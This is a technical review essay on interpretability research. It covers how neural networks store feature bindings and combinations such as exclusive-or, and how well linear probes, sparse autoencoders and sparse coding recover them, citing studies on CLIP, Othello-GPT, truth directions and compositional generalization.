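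If a probe can tell such swapped pairs apart on new examples, the network must store something about which part goes with which, beyond the sum of its parts. The two-object test of CLIP's image embeddings provided this kind of evidence. In the same study, Koishigarina and colleagues probed CLIP's text embeddings. Linear probes identified the colour of a given object 100% of the time, compared with 85% for an encoder trained to ignore the pairing. With more objects, accuracy on images fell gradually to about 60%, while accuracy on text stayed above 80%. A probe using only which colours were present would be right about half the time with two objects, and less often with more, so the embeddings kept some information about the pairing even in crowded scenes.

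Their other test is weaker evidence of binding, because a linear probe could pass it without any information about which colour belongs to which shape. They showed CLIP pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained a single red sphere. Linear probes detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in pictures with up to 35 objects. The researchers take this as evidence of binding because a list of the features present would hardly change when the red sphere is added. But a sum of parts also reflects how many times each feature occurs. Without the red sphere, there are as many red objects as cubes, and with it there is one more red object. A linear probe can detect this difference by subtracting one count from the other.

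### Fillers and roles

*Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) describes the classic scheme for storing such pairings, the *tensor product representation*, or filler-role code. A *role* is a position in a structure, such as "colour of the circle" or "subject of the sentence", and a *filler* is what occupies it, such as "red" or "the chef". Each role and filler has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, producing a table of products. It then adds up the tables for all the pairs. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, each entry of the table is a separate unit that multiplies one feature of the role by one feature of the filler.

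In the simplest case, the fillers are red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and the roles are circle = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1). The two pictures then have different codes:

| Entry in the table | Red circle, blue square | Blue circle, red square |
|---|---|---|
| Red × circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red × square | 0 | 1 |
| Blue × circle | 0 | 1 |
| Blue × square | 1 | 0 |

In both pictures, the two entries for red add up to 1, and so do those for blue, circle and square. A plain sum of parts would keep only these totals.

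Storing a binding involves multiplication, but reading it back does not. Write the code as

H = c₁r₁ᵀ + c₂r₂ᵀ + …,

where cᵢ is the filler in role i and rᵢ is the vector for that role. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, then for each role j there is a vector uⱼ whose product with rⱼ is 1 and whose product with every other role vector is 0. Multiplying the table by it gives

H·uⱼ = c₁(r₁·uⱼ) + c₂(r₂·uⱼ) + … = cⱼ.

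All the other fillers drop out. A probe for "the circle is red" then scores cⱼ along the direction for red. Since uⱼ and that direction are fixed, the readout is a weighted sum of the entries of H, which makes it a linear probe. For a linear probe, "red, as the colour of the circle" is one more feature with its own direction.

Binding a filler with p entries to a role with q entries takes a table with p × q entries, while storing the two vectors side by side would take only p + q. For example, if fillers have 100 entries and roles have 50, the table has 5,000, more than a typical activation width of 4,096. Binding one full activation vector of 4,096 entries to another would take almost 17 million. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later literature as a collection of tricks for avoiding such large tables, usually by compressing them into fewer dimensions.

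Compression brings back superposition, as in the scheme Ax + By, where two fixed random matrices, A and B, write the features of two objects, x and y, into the same d dimensions. Each matrix acts as a slot. If the first object is red, the activation contains A times the "red" direction, and if the second is red, it contains B times that direction. In high dimensions these two vectors are almost perpendicular, so linear probes can read both, with some interference. Each slot adds to k, the number of active features. With 64 active features per slot and 1,024 dimensions, four slots produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and a probe for a single feature in a single slot errs about 16% of the time. CLIP's loss of accuracy as scenes become more crowded would fit such a code, though other explanations are possible. Smolensky observed that filler-role codes saturate "gracefully"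 as structures get larger, so accuracy should decline gradually.

Slots also mean there is no single direction for "red". Wattenberg and Viégas work through a hypothetical case with toxic language. Suppose a layer multiplies the previous token's activation by a matrix A and adds the result to the current token's activation. If v is the direction for toxicity, a toxic word now shows up along v at its own position and along Av at the next. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word, may learn only Av and so miss toxicity in the current word.

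### Evidence for filler-role codes

Zhang and McCoy fitted filler-role codes to the activations of six language and text-embedding models, including Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The codes explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models and more than 60% in the language models. They then used the unbinding method above to build linear probes for subject, verb and object directly from the fitted codes, without training on labels. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, so linear probes can detect whether the actor sees the chef or the chef sees the actor.

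This establishes that the models store which word has which role. It is weaker evidence that the roles share fillers, because a code with enough entries can also fit unrelated directions for "actor as subject" and "actor as object". In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the fillers had 128 entries for only 82 words, which is enough to allow this. However, they found in an exploratory test that the codes generalized to pairs they had left out of the fitting, which unrelated directions would not explain.

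They also found a case where linear probes fell short. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers and fitted filler-role codes to the hidden states. When they replaced the hidden states with the fitted ones, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. Yet in some of the networks, linear probes, whether trained or built from the code, were much less accurate at certain positions. The unbinding argument's guarantee of a perfect linear readout applies to the table itself and doesn't extend to the network's activations, because they are a transformed and imperfect copy of the table.

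Othello-GPT provides another test, with the 64 squares as roles and mine, theirs and empty as fillers. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces the usual 192 linear directions, one for each square and state, with a probe that combines 64 square vectors and three state vectors. This probe reached 99% accuracy with less than 60% as many parameters, while ordinary probes compressed to the same size by a standard method reached only 85%. For a given square and state, the new probe is still linear in the activation, and its directions closely matched those of the ordinary probes.

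The accuracy alone does not show that the network has this structure, because the same kind of probe reached 99% on artificial activations in which each square and state had its own random direction. The square vectors are more informative, since about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among them were also its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the square vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. The researchers do not claim that Othello-GPT itself uses a filler-role code.

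Networks can also store a binding in a form that linear probes would miss. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a 2023 finding by Feng and Steinhardt that some language models seem to mark related tokens with a shared identifier. Multiplying each token's activation by a certain matrix gives nearly the same result for tokens that belong together. The identifiers may be different in every text, so no fixed direction in a single token's activation means "belongs to the circle". A linear probe given both activations would still miss the binding, because even with only two possible identifiers, "these tokens match" is the negation of exclusive-or, and a decoder has to compare the two activations to detect it.

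## Combinations that networks compute and store in their own directions

A linear probe cannot read an exclusive-or from a network that stores only the two components. But the network's nonlinear layers can compute the exclusive-or and store it along its own direction, where a linear probe can read it. This is the main reply to the argument that linear probes miss combined concepts, and there is evidence that networks do this even for combinations with no obvious use.

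### A third direction

If a layer has three perpendicular directions of length 1, for A, B and "exactly one of A and B", the four combinations of A and B have the coordinates (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any set of its corners from the rest. So all 16 rules on A and B are linearly separable, including exclusive-or and its negation.

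The third direction need not hold the exclusive-or itself. If it holds "A and B", a probe can compute

A + B − 2 × (A and B),

which is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The price is a smaller margin. The true and false cases are 0.41 apart, compared with 1 when the exclusive-or has its own direction, so noise causes more errors. Still, a network that computes conjunctions for its own purposes makes exclusive-ors readable as a by-product.

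### Alice, Bob and "not"

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models often represent the exclusive-or of features that they represent linearly. In 2024, Sam Marks ran experiments to refute this, but the results supported Shah. Marks used Llama-2-13B, now an old model, and the city statements from the discussion of Cover's formula, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three yes-or-no properties: whether Alice was speaking, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

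Marks trained linear probes on the layer-14 activation at the final full stop and tested them on held-out statements. The probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly perfect. The most surprising one detected whether exactly one of *Alice is speaking* and *the statement contains 'not'* was true, a property that a language model has no evident reason to track. The result was similar when Marks moved the names to the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

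Two checks support this result. In the first, Marks averaged the activations of the negated and plain statements separately, then subtracted each group's average from its members. Linear probes could then no longer read negation well, but they could still read the exclusive-or of negation and speaker. This rules out the possibility that the network computes only OR, because a probe would need the negation direction to recover exclusive-or from it.

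In the second check, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. Probes on the shuffled model could still distinguish Alice from Bob and detect "not", but they did not classify the exclusive-or of the two any better than the 75% accuracy achievable with OR alone. The trained model's exclusive-or directions must therefore depend on something it learned.

Other researchers got weaker results when they tried to replicate this. One used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, again with Alice or Bob in front. Probes identified the speaker and the review's sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but they identified the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75% accuracy, depending on the layer. Noisy components may explain part of this, since two independent answers that are each right 90% of the time give the right exclusive-or only 82% of the time. Another researcher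 tested Pythia-70m, a very small model, and found that probes for the exclusive-or exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer, at one point in training. So the near-perfect scores may depend on the model and on how clearly it represents the components.

One proposed explanation is that a network computes A slightly differently when B is present. For example, an attention head that helps to detect both may contribute less to A when it is also detecting B. If A adds the vector u to the activation when B is absent and u′ when B is present, the four activations no longer form a parallelogram. The midpoints of the diagonals are then (u′ − u)/2 apart, and a probe can use that gap to read the exclusive-or. Interference between features would then make the exclusive-or readable, although it usually makes probing harder.

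### Every pair in one layer

Hänni and colleagues showed that a single layer can make *every* pairwise conjunction of its input features readable, with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(A + B − 1). Their *universal AND* construction shares neurons instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a small random set of the n input features, with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron then responds only when at least two of its features are active.
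2. To read "A and B", find the neurons that happen to be connected to both features and average their activations.
3. If A and B are both active and nothing else is, each of these neurons outputs exactly 1, and so does the average.
4. If only A is active, one of these neurons responds only if it is also connected to some other active feature. If neither is active, it needs two others. When few features are active at once, such coincidences are rare, and averaging dilutes them.

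For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron is connected to each feature with probability 5%. About 25 neurons are connected to both features in any pair. When A and two other features are active but B is not, the reading for "A and B" averages about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always gives the right answer. The same 10,000 neurons are used for all 499,500 pairs.

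Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active features k and a fixed error ε, the required width grows only as a power of log n. If the inputs are in superposition too, the width grows roughly as √n. A wide enough layer with random weights also makes all the conjunctions readable, because a ReLU neuron responds more strongly to two active features if its weights for them have the same sign. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others.

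Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's result, and they warn that probes may find concepts that the network never uses. The warning is sound, but the explanation does not fit easily with the shuffled model, where probing the random layers did not recover the exclusive-or. That failure does not contradict the theorem, which concerns very wide layers and a readout built from known weights. A probe trained on 2,400 statements may miss a faint signal that such a readout would find. Another researcher's simulations with small random networks are consistent with this, since the exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

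The guarantees also require layers far wider than real ones. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the factor log⁸ n in the width is about 25 billion. That is about a twentieth of the number of pairs, but no real layer has close to that many neurons. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no features, and it does not show that training will find such weights.

### What training finds

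Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the universal-AND task, typically with 1,000 neurons and 100 features, three of them active at a time. The network learned to compute the conjunctions, but with a different circuit from the construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which most weights are zero. Every neuron in the trained network had a substantial weight for every feature, and each weight was roughly 0.1 or −0.25.

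For any pair A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other features, they respond as follows:

| Active | Both weights positive (++) | Positive for A only (+−) | Positive for B only (−+) | Both negative (−−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
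| B only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so every rule on A and B is a weighted sum of them. For "A and B", the weights are 4, −4, −4 and 4. Other active features add noise, but the readout reduces it by averaging over the many neurons in each class. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse one when few features are active, because every neuron helps with every pair. With ten or more active features, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as multiplying the sum of A and B by 0.4.

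The setup was favorable because the inputs were not in superposition and a large trained readout served every pair. Other experiments suggest that the training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network seemed to do better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, but a later study traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the task. Without that term, training with squared error produced a network that ignored half of the features. Training with a higher exponent in the loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, produced a network that shared its neurons among all 100.

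### Storing is cheaper than computing

A layer can store exponentially many features when few are active at once, but this doesn't mean it can compute exponentially many combinations of them. Adler and Shavit showed why in a 2024 result that Shi and colleagues review. The network's weights must specify which new features to compute, and a layer of width d has only about d² weights.

The number of bits in a network's weights limits how many chosen conjunctions it can output. Suppose a network of width d must output N chosen conjunctions in a chosen order. There are N! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log₂ N. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, N can be at most of order d²/log d. For example, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 268 million bits, enough to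 specify the order of about 12 million conjunctions, whereas a million features have 500 billion pairs.

Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to this limit when at most two features are active. These networks use about √N × log N neurons, and both their inputs and outputs are in superposition.

This is consistent with the universal-AND theorem because the two results concern different tasks. Universal AND is one fixed function, and the readout, which is outside the network, specifies which pair to read. Adler and Shavit require the network to be able to compute *any* chosen list and to output the results in a shared code that the next layer can use. Their bound applies to that whole family of tasks, so a network may compute one particular list with fewer resources.

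A network can therefore give a dedicated direction to only a small share of all possible combinations. Many others may happen to be readable by a probe, but less accurately and with no assurance that the network uses them.

### A combination that models use

To show that a network uses a combination, researchers have to change that combination and observe the effect. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) did this for the agreement of two negations. They gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". If the two describe the same event, the claim is true when both are negated or neither is, and false otherwise. This agreement is the negation of exclusive-or. If the events differ, the right answer is "unknown".

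They looked for a 64-dimensional subspace of the activation that carries agreement. To test a candidate, they replaced the part of one prompt's activation in that subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt, and checked whether the resulting answer matched the prediction. Some swaps changed one negation and others changed both, so a subspace that carried only one negation would fail. At the last token of the claim, the predictions were right at least 99.9% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 99.8% in Phi-4 Mini Instruct, even for the worst type of swap.

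The separate negations were harder to isolate. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures at the last token of the claim were 88% for the claim's negation and 70% for the assumption's. By the token where the model answers, these figures had fallen to 13% and 15%, while agreement stayed above 99%. The model appears to combine the two negations early and then rely on the result. The subspace, learned only from sentences with "did not", also worked for "never" and even "failed to".

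When the events match, agreement and the answer "true" always coincide, so the subspace may hold the model's decision rather than agreement itself. When the replacement came from a prompt whose events did not match but whose agreement was the same, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. Either the model does not compute agreement for unrelated events, or it represents that agreement differently.

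### Why such directions should ruin probes

Marks thought extra directions could harm probes as well as help them. If a researcher trains a probe for A on data in which B is never present, "A" and "exactly one of A and B" (the exclusive-or) are the same label. Training therefore doesn't favor one direction over the other, and the probe will use both. When B is present, the exclusive-or is true only if A is false, so the two parts of the probe work against each other.

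The outcome depends on *salience*, which is how much the activations vary along a direction. Let a be 1 if A is present and −1 if it is absent, and let x be 1 if exactly one of A and B is present and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the directions for A, B and the exclusive-or are perpendicular, and that the activation contains s × a along the first and t × x along the third. A probe trained without B points along the difference between the two class averages, so its weights on these directions are proportional to s and t. Its score is then

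s²a + t²x.

In training, x = a, so the score is (s² + t²)a. Once B is present, x = −a, and the score becomes (s² − t²)a. Without noise, this gives:

| Salience of A and of the exclusive-or (s, t) | Score for A when B is absent | Score for A when B is present | Accuracy when B is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 100% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | −3 | 0% |

Marks's argument concerns the middle row. If a model represented every exclusive-or as strongly as its components, then any feature that was constant in the training data could reduce a probe's accuracy to chance, even if that feature had nothing to do with the label. To find a good direction for truth, a researcher would need training data that varied in every feature the model represents. If exclusive-ors of three or more features counted too, 20 features would produce more than a million extra directions.

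Real probes usually do better than this, as Marks acknowledged. In the same experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, so the premise of equal salience must be wrong in at least some cases. Marks's plots also give evidence against it. When Marks ordered the directions in the activations by how much variance they explained, negation appeared on the first and the speaker on the third, but their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onward.

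Shah replied that models represent *basic* features more strongly than *derived* ones, and gave two possible reasons. If exclusive-ors arise by accident, they should be represented weakly, and combinations of three or more features more weakly still. If the model computes them because they are sometimes useful, it should still devote more capacity to basic features, which are useful more often. Marks doubted that the second reason could explain a combination such as "true" and "banana", but found the first plausible. Shah also pointed out that a basic feature need not be logically simple, since truth can be basic for a model even where it is formally an exclusive-or.

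Newgas's circuit gives a concrete reason for a difference in salience. To read A from the four classes of neurons, a probe needs weights of about 4, 2.7, −4 and −2.7. To read the exclusive-or, it needs 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3, a list 2.4 times as long. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it should favour A. (Newgas notes that the preference can reverse for some weight distributions and penalties, but one of the two directions will still be favoured.)

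A probe trained without B may not learn either of these exact readouts, but we can also use the table of responses to work out what a simple probe would do. Suppose the probe points along the difference between the average activations with and without A, and the classes have the sizes typical of Newgas's network. When B is present, the probe still scores inputs with A above those without, and the gap between them is 87% of what it was in training. However, B raises both scores, which leaves inputs without A only just below the old threshold. The probe could therefore easily fail a test of accuracy even though it would pass one of ranking.

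### Truth and negation across layers

In the city statements, truth is the exclusive-or of whether the city is in the named country and whether the statement contains "not". "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and adding "not" makes it false. A probe trained only on statements without "not" cannot distinguish "this statement is true" from "the city is in that country", because the two always match in its training data.

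In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained such probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without "not". But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probes from the middle layers generalized well to negated statements.

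Salience explains the change. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a general truth direction and how much lay along a direction whose meaning flips with "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10% (last row of the salience table). At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Earlier research had found both directions at layer 12 and treated the pair as the model's representation of truth. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 instead shows the model partway through a transition from the flipping direction to the general one.

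So Marks's failure does occur in practice, and it can be worse than guessing. But it depends on the layer, and here the network removes it by computing the combination that the researcher wants. Accuracy on held-out statements of the familiar kind doesn't reveal the failure, because it is near-perfect both before and after the change. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements also depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. However, it counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, and a probe could reach that while still relying partly on the wrong direction.

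### Easy features take up more of the variance

Networks also represent some features more strongly than others when they matter equally for the task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which extends exclusive-or to four inputs. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists.

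In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then examined the last layer before the output, where both features must be linearly readable because the output units are linear. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard one about 5%, although both played the same role in the output. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift.

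Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, which spreads the feature's variance over several intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained the networks on the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

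The bias toward easily learned features is common but not universal. It also appeared in transformers, and features that were rare in the training data accounted for less of the variance in the networks' representations. But fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when they were trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In one task, residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

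Methods that find the largest sources of variance tend to miss the hard feature. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no trace of the hard one. Comparing networks with a standard similarity measure was also misleading, because a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

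A linear probe trained with labels avoids this problem because it is fitted to separate the classes, however little variance that involves. The network's own output unit was a linear probe on this layer, and it decoded the hard feature without error. The bias may even protect probes for simple features. If A had ten times the variance of its exclusive-or with B, a probe for A trained without B would keep (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or 82%, of its score once B appeared. A probe for the exclusive-or would have to detect a much weaker signal, so it would need more labelled examples and be more easily disrupted by noise.

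## Experiments on new combinations of known concepts

In early layers, truth probes failed on statements with "not" because the network gave a combination of two features its own direction. A probe can also fail on a new combination when the network stores only single features. If two features never occur together in the training data, training does not prevent one from interfering with the probe for the other. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld certain combinations during training, then tested linear probes, SAEs and sparse coding on those combinations.

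### A probe that fails on a new pair

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. At most two are active at once, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the probe predicts whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. It is trained on inputs that contain either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, then tested on inputs that contain features 1 and 3.

Suppose that the three arrows point 120 degrees apart, as in the red, green and blue example, but the first is twice as long as the others. Only one line classifies all the training inputs correctly. It runs parallel to arrow 2, so feature 2 has no effect on the score, which is

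score = f₁ − 0.5·f₃ − 0.5.

When features 1 and 2 are active, the score is f₁ − 0.5, which is right. When features 2 and 3 are active, the score is always negative, which is also right because feature 1 is absent. On the new pair, features 1 and 3, feature 3 lowers the score. If f₁ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.9, the score is −0.15, and the probe wrongly outputs "no". If all values are equally likely, the probe misses half of the inputs where feature 1 exceeds 0.5 and gets all others right, for an accuracy of 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derived a formula for other angles, and their simulations matched it. Accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%, depending on the angles.

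Most of the loss on the new pair comes from the gap in the training data, and only a small part from the limits of linear readout under superposition. No line can be perfect on both pairs that contain feature 1, because it would have to run parallel to both arrow 2 and arrow 3. But a line perpendicular to arrow 1, three eighths of the way along it, scores 94% on each of these pairs and 100% on the third.

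### The larger test

The main experiments use 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at once. Each active feature has a random value between 0 and 1, and the activation is h = Wf, where the columns of W are random directions. The label is again whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. In training, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list, while inputs without feature 1 can contain any of the others. In the OOD test, feature 1 is always present and occurs only with features from the second half.

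This gives a probe two misleading clues about feature 1. With 100 features, a feature from the first half is active in 18% of the training inputs that contain feature 1 and in 10% of those that don't, so it is weak evidence that feature 1 is present. A feature from the second half never occurs with feature 1 in training, so it is conclusive evidence there that feature 1 is absent. Using either clue can improve the probe's performance in training, but both clues point the wrong way in the test.

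The linear baseline first uses a regression to estimate the value of every feature from h, then uses a classifier to predict the label from these estimates. Both steps are linear, so together they amount to one linear probe. The regression trains on the true feature values, which nobody has for a real model.

### Sparse coding with FISTA

Given the dictionary W, sparse coding looks for the list of feature values f′ that minimizes

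½‖h − Wf′‖² + λ(|f′₁| + |f′₂| + … + |f′ₙ|).

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of h, and the second penalizes large values and so favours lists that are mostly zero. The constant λ sets the balance. *FISTA* (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) finds the minimum as follows:

1. Set all estimates to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction, Wf′, from h. The remainder is the residual.
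3. Read the residual along every feature direction, and change each estimate by a small multiple of its reading.
4. Move every estimate toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.
5. Push the estimates a little further in the direction of their latest change, which speeds up convergence, and return to step 2.

The first pass is just a linear readout with a threshold. The later passes remove interference, because once feature 1 accounts for part of h, that part no longer affects the readings of the other features. For the input that misled the probe, with f₁ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.9, the first pass gives estimates of 0.51, 0 and 0.02, so feature 3 seems almost absent. Within 20 more passes, the estimates reach 0.8, 0 and 0.9. (This calculation uses a negligible λ, rules out negative values and skips step 5.)

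FISTA uses only h and W, so its result doesn't depend on which features occurred together in the training data. When W is unknown, *dictionary learning* estimates it from a collection of activations by alternating between running FISTA with the current W and adjusting W to improve the reconstructions. Vompa compares the fixed encoder of a ReLU SAE to an algorithm like FISTA without the later passes.

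### Accuracy on the new combinations

Sparse coding with the true dictionary was right on about 97% of the new combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained the answer, even where linear probes often missed it.

Sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 92% for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more features, dictionary learning failed and sparse coding did worse than the probe. In a separate test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, sparse coding reached 88% and the probe 68% once sparse coding had at least 1,000 training examples. A classifier on SAE codes had no consistent advantage over one on the raw activations at any size.

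These results are weaker evidence against linear probes than the project's code page suggests. On that page, *Compositional Sparse OOD*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write that probes "degrade sharply" and cite a mean correlation below 0.1 at 10,000 features. That correlation measures how well the regression recovers the values of all the features, not how often the probe gets the label right. It has to be low because the average R² can be at most d/n. The 47 dimensions for 100 features fit the formula 2k ln(n/k), which would give about 140 dimensions for 10,000 features. The average R² could then be at most 1.4%, and the average correlation at most 0.12.

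In the same 10,000-feature test, the regression's best single estimate still had an AUC of about 0.93 on the new combinations, so a linear readout could rank most of the inputs correctly. Some of the probe's errors may come from a misplaced threshold, since the newly co-occurring features can lower all the scores together.

### The dictionary or the encoder

To find out why SAEs failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This should have closed most of the gap if the encoder had been the main problem, but it made little difference. The correlation between recovered and true values stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for FISTA with a dictionary from ordinary dictionary learning. FISTA with the true dictionary was nearly perfect, so they concluded that the SAEs' dictionaries were the problem.

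The learned directions support this, since at 5,000 features their average cosine with the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, both for SAEs and for ordinary dictionary learning. Their lengths were about right, and correcting them did not help. With wrong directions, the SAEs also activated mostly the wrong features. A Top-K SAE, which activates a fixed number of features, activated about ten per input, the correct number, but only 3% of them were right. A ReLU SAE activated about 120, of which fewer than 1% were right.

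At small sizes, the encoder seems to matter more. With 100 features, the Top-K SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using the SAE's dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87. In another experiment of the same size, the SAE's own codes levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 regardless of the amount of training data. In the three-feature example, an SAE with a larger encoder reconstructed the training pairs almost perfectly but treated every input with the new pair as if it contained one of the old pairs.

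In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure on new combinations to the fixed encoder and report that FISTA substantially improves results "even when using a dictionary learned by an SAE". In the full text, they attribute it to the dictionary, although an appendix also describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder. The dictionary explanation is well supported at 5,000 features, where no method learned the right directions, but at 100 features both the encoder and the dictionary can fail.

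### How far the result reaches

The label in these experiments depends on how strong feature 1 is, whereas most probes are used to detect whether a concept is present. Presence is easier to detect than strength. Suppose feature 1 in the three-feature example is always 0 or 1. Then f₁ − 0.5·f₃ is at least 0.5 when feature 1 is present and at most 0 when it is absent. With a threshold of 0.25, the probe that scored 75% on the new pair detects the presence of feature 1 correctly on every input.

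A rough calculation for the larger test supports the same conclusion. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active, the interference along feature 1's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, a probe along that direction misclassifies about 20% of inputs when the task is to detect whether a value between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5, but only 2.3% when the value is always 0 or 1. A trained probe can cancel some of the interference, but it will still make more errors when the value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

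The OOD test differs from the training distribution in more than its feature combinations. Feature 1 is present in every test input, so each answer depends on that feature's exact strength. The training distribution also includes inputs without feature 1, many of which are easy. A probe could therefore score lower on the OOD test even if the new combinations did not affect it. A cleaner comparison would use familiar combinations in which feature 1 is always present. This problem does not affect the ranking of the methods, since they were all given the same test.

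For real models, nobody has the true dictionary, so sparse coding has to rely on a learned one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the three methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. In each case, a simple classifier made the final prediction. These are the average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
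|---|---|---|
| Sparse codes, learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. But its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points on each model. On Pythia-70M, with 1,000 test texts per task, that is about 14 of 8,000 texts. The results show that sparse coding can work with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but they don't show that it is worth the extra computation on tasks like these.

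The tasks also contained only familiar kinds of text, so they did not test new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, and none seems to have appeared since. The truth probes trained without "not" are a small test of this kind, and their success depended on the layer, although every probe was linear.

### When the model itself gets a combination wrong

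Overlapping directions could also cause errors in the model's own processing. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the directions of separate concepts to try to predict which combinations a model would get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. They did not train probes to detect concepts.

Their measure, *compositional interference*, sums the absolute cosines between one concept's direction and those of the others in the combination, divides by the number of directions, and takes the highest result. For two concepts with one direction each, it is half the absolute cosine between those directions.

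They first tested it on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". They trained small transformers on 4% to 80% of the possible commands and tested them on the rest. In every model with accuracy between 20% and 99%, the commands with the most interference also had the most errors, and neither command length nor word co-occurrence explained the pattern.

They then tried two-step questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" on Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately. They computed the direction for each step by taking the activation vector at the last token of the single-step question and subtracting the average for similar questions. In all three models, accuracy fell as interference rose. When they grouped Llama's questions by interference, the correlation between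 interference and accuracy across groups was −0.855. Grouping averages out much of the variation between individual questions, so predictions for single questions would be less reliable.

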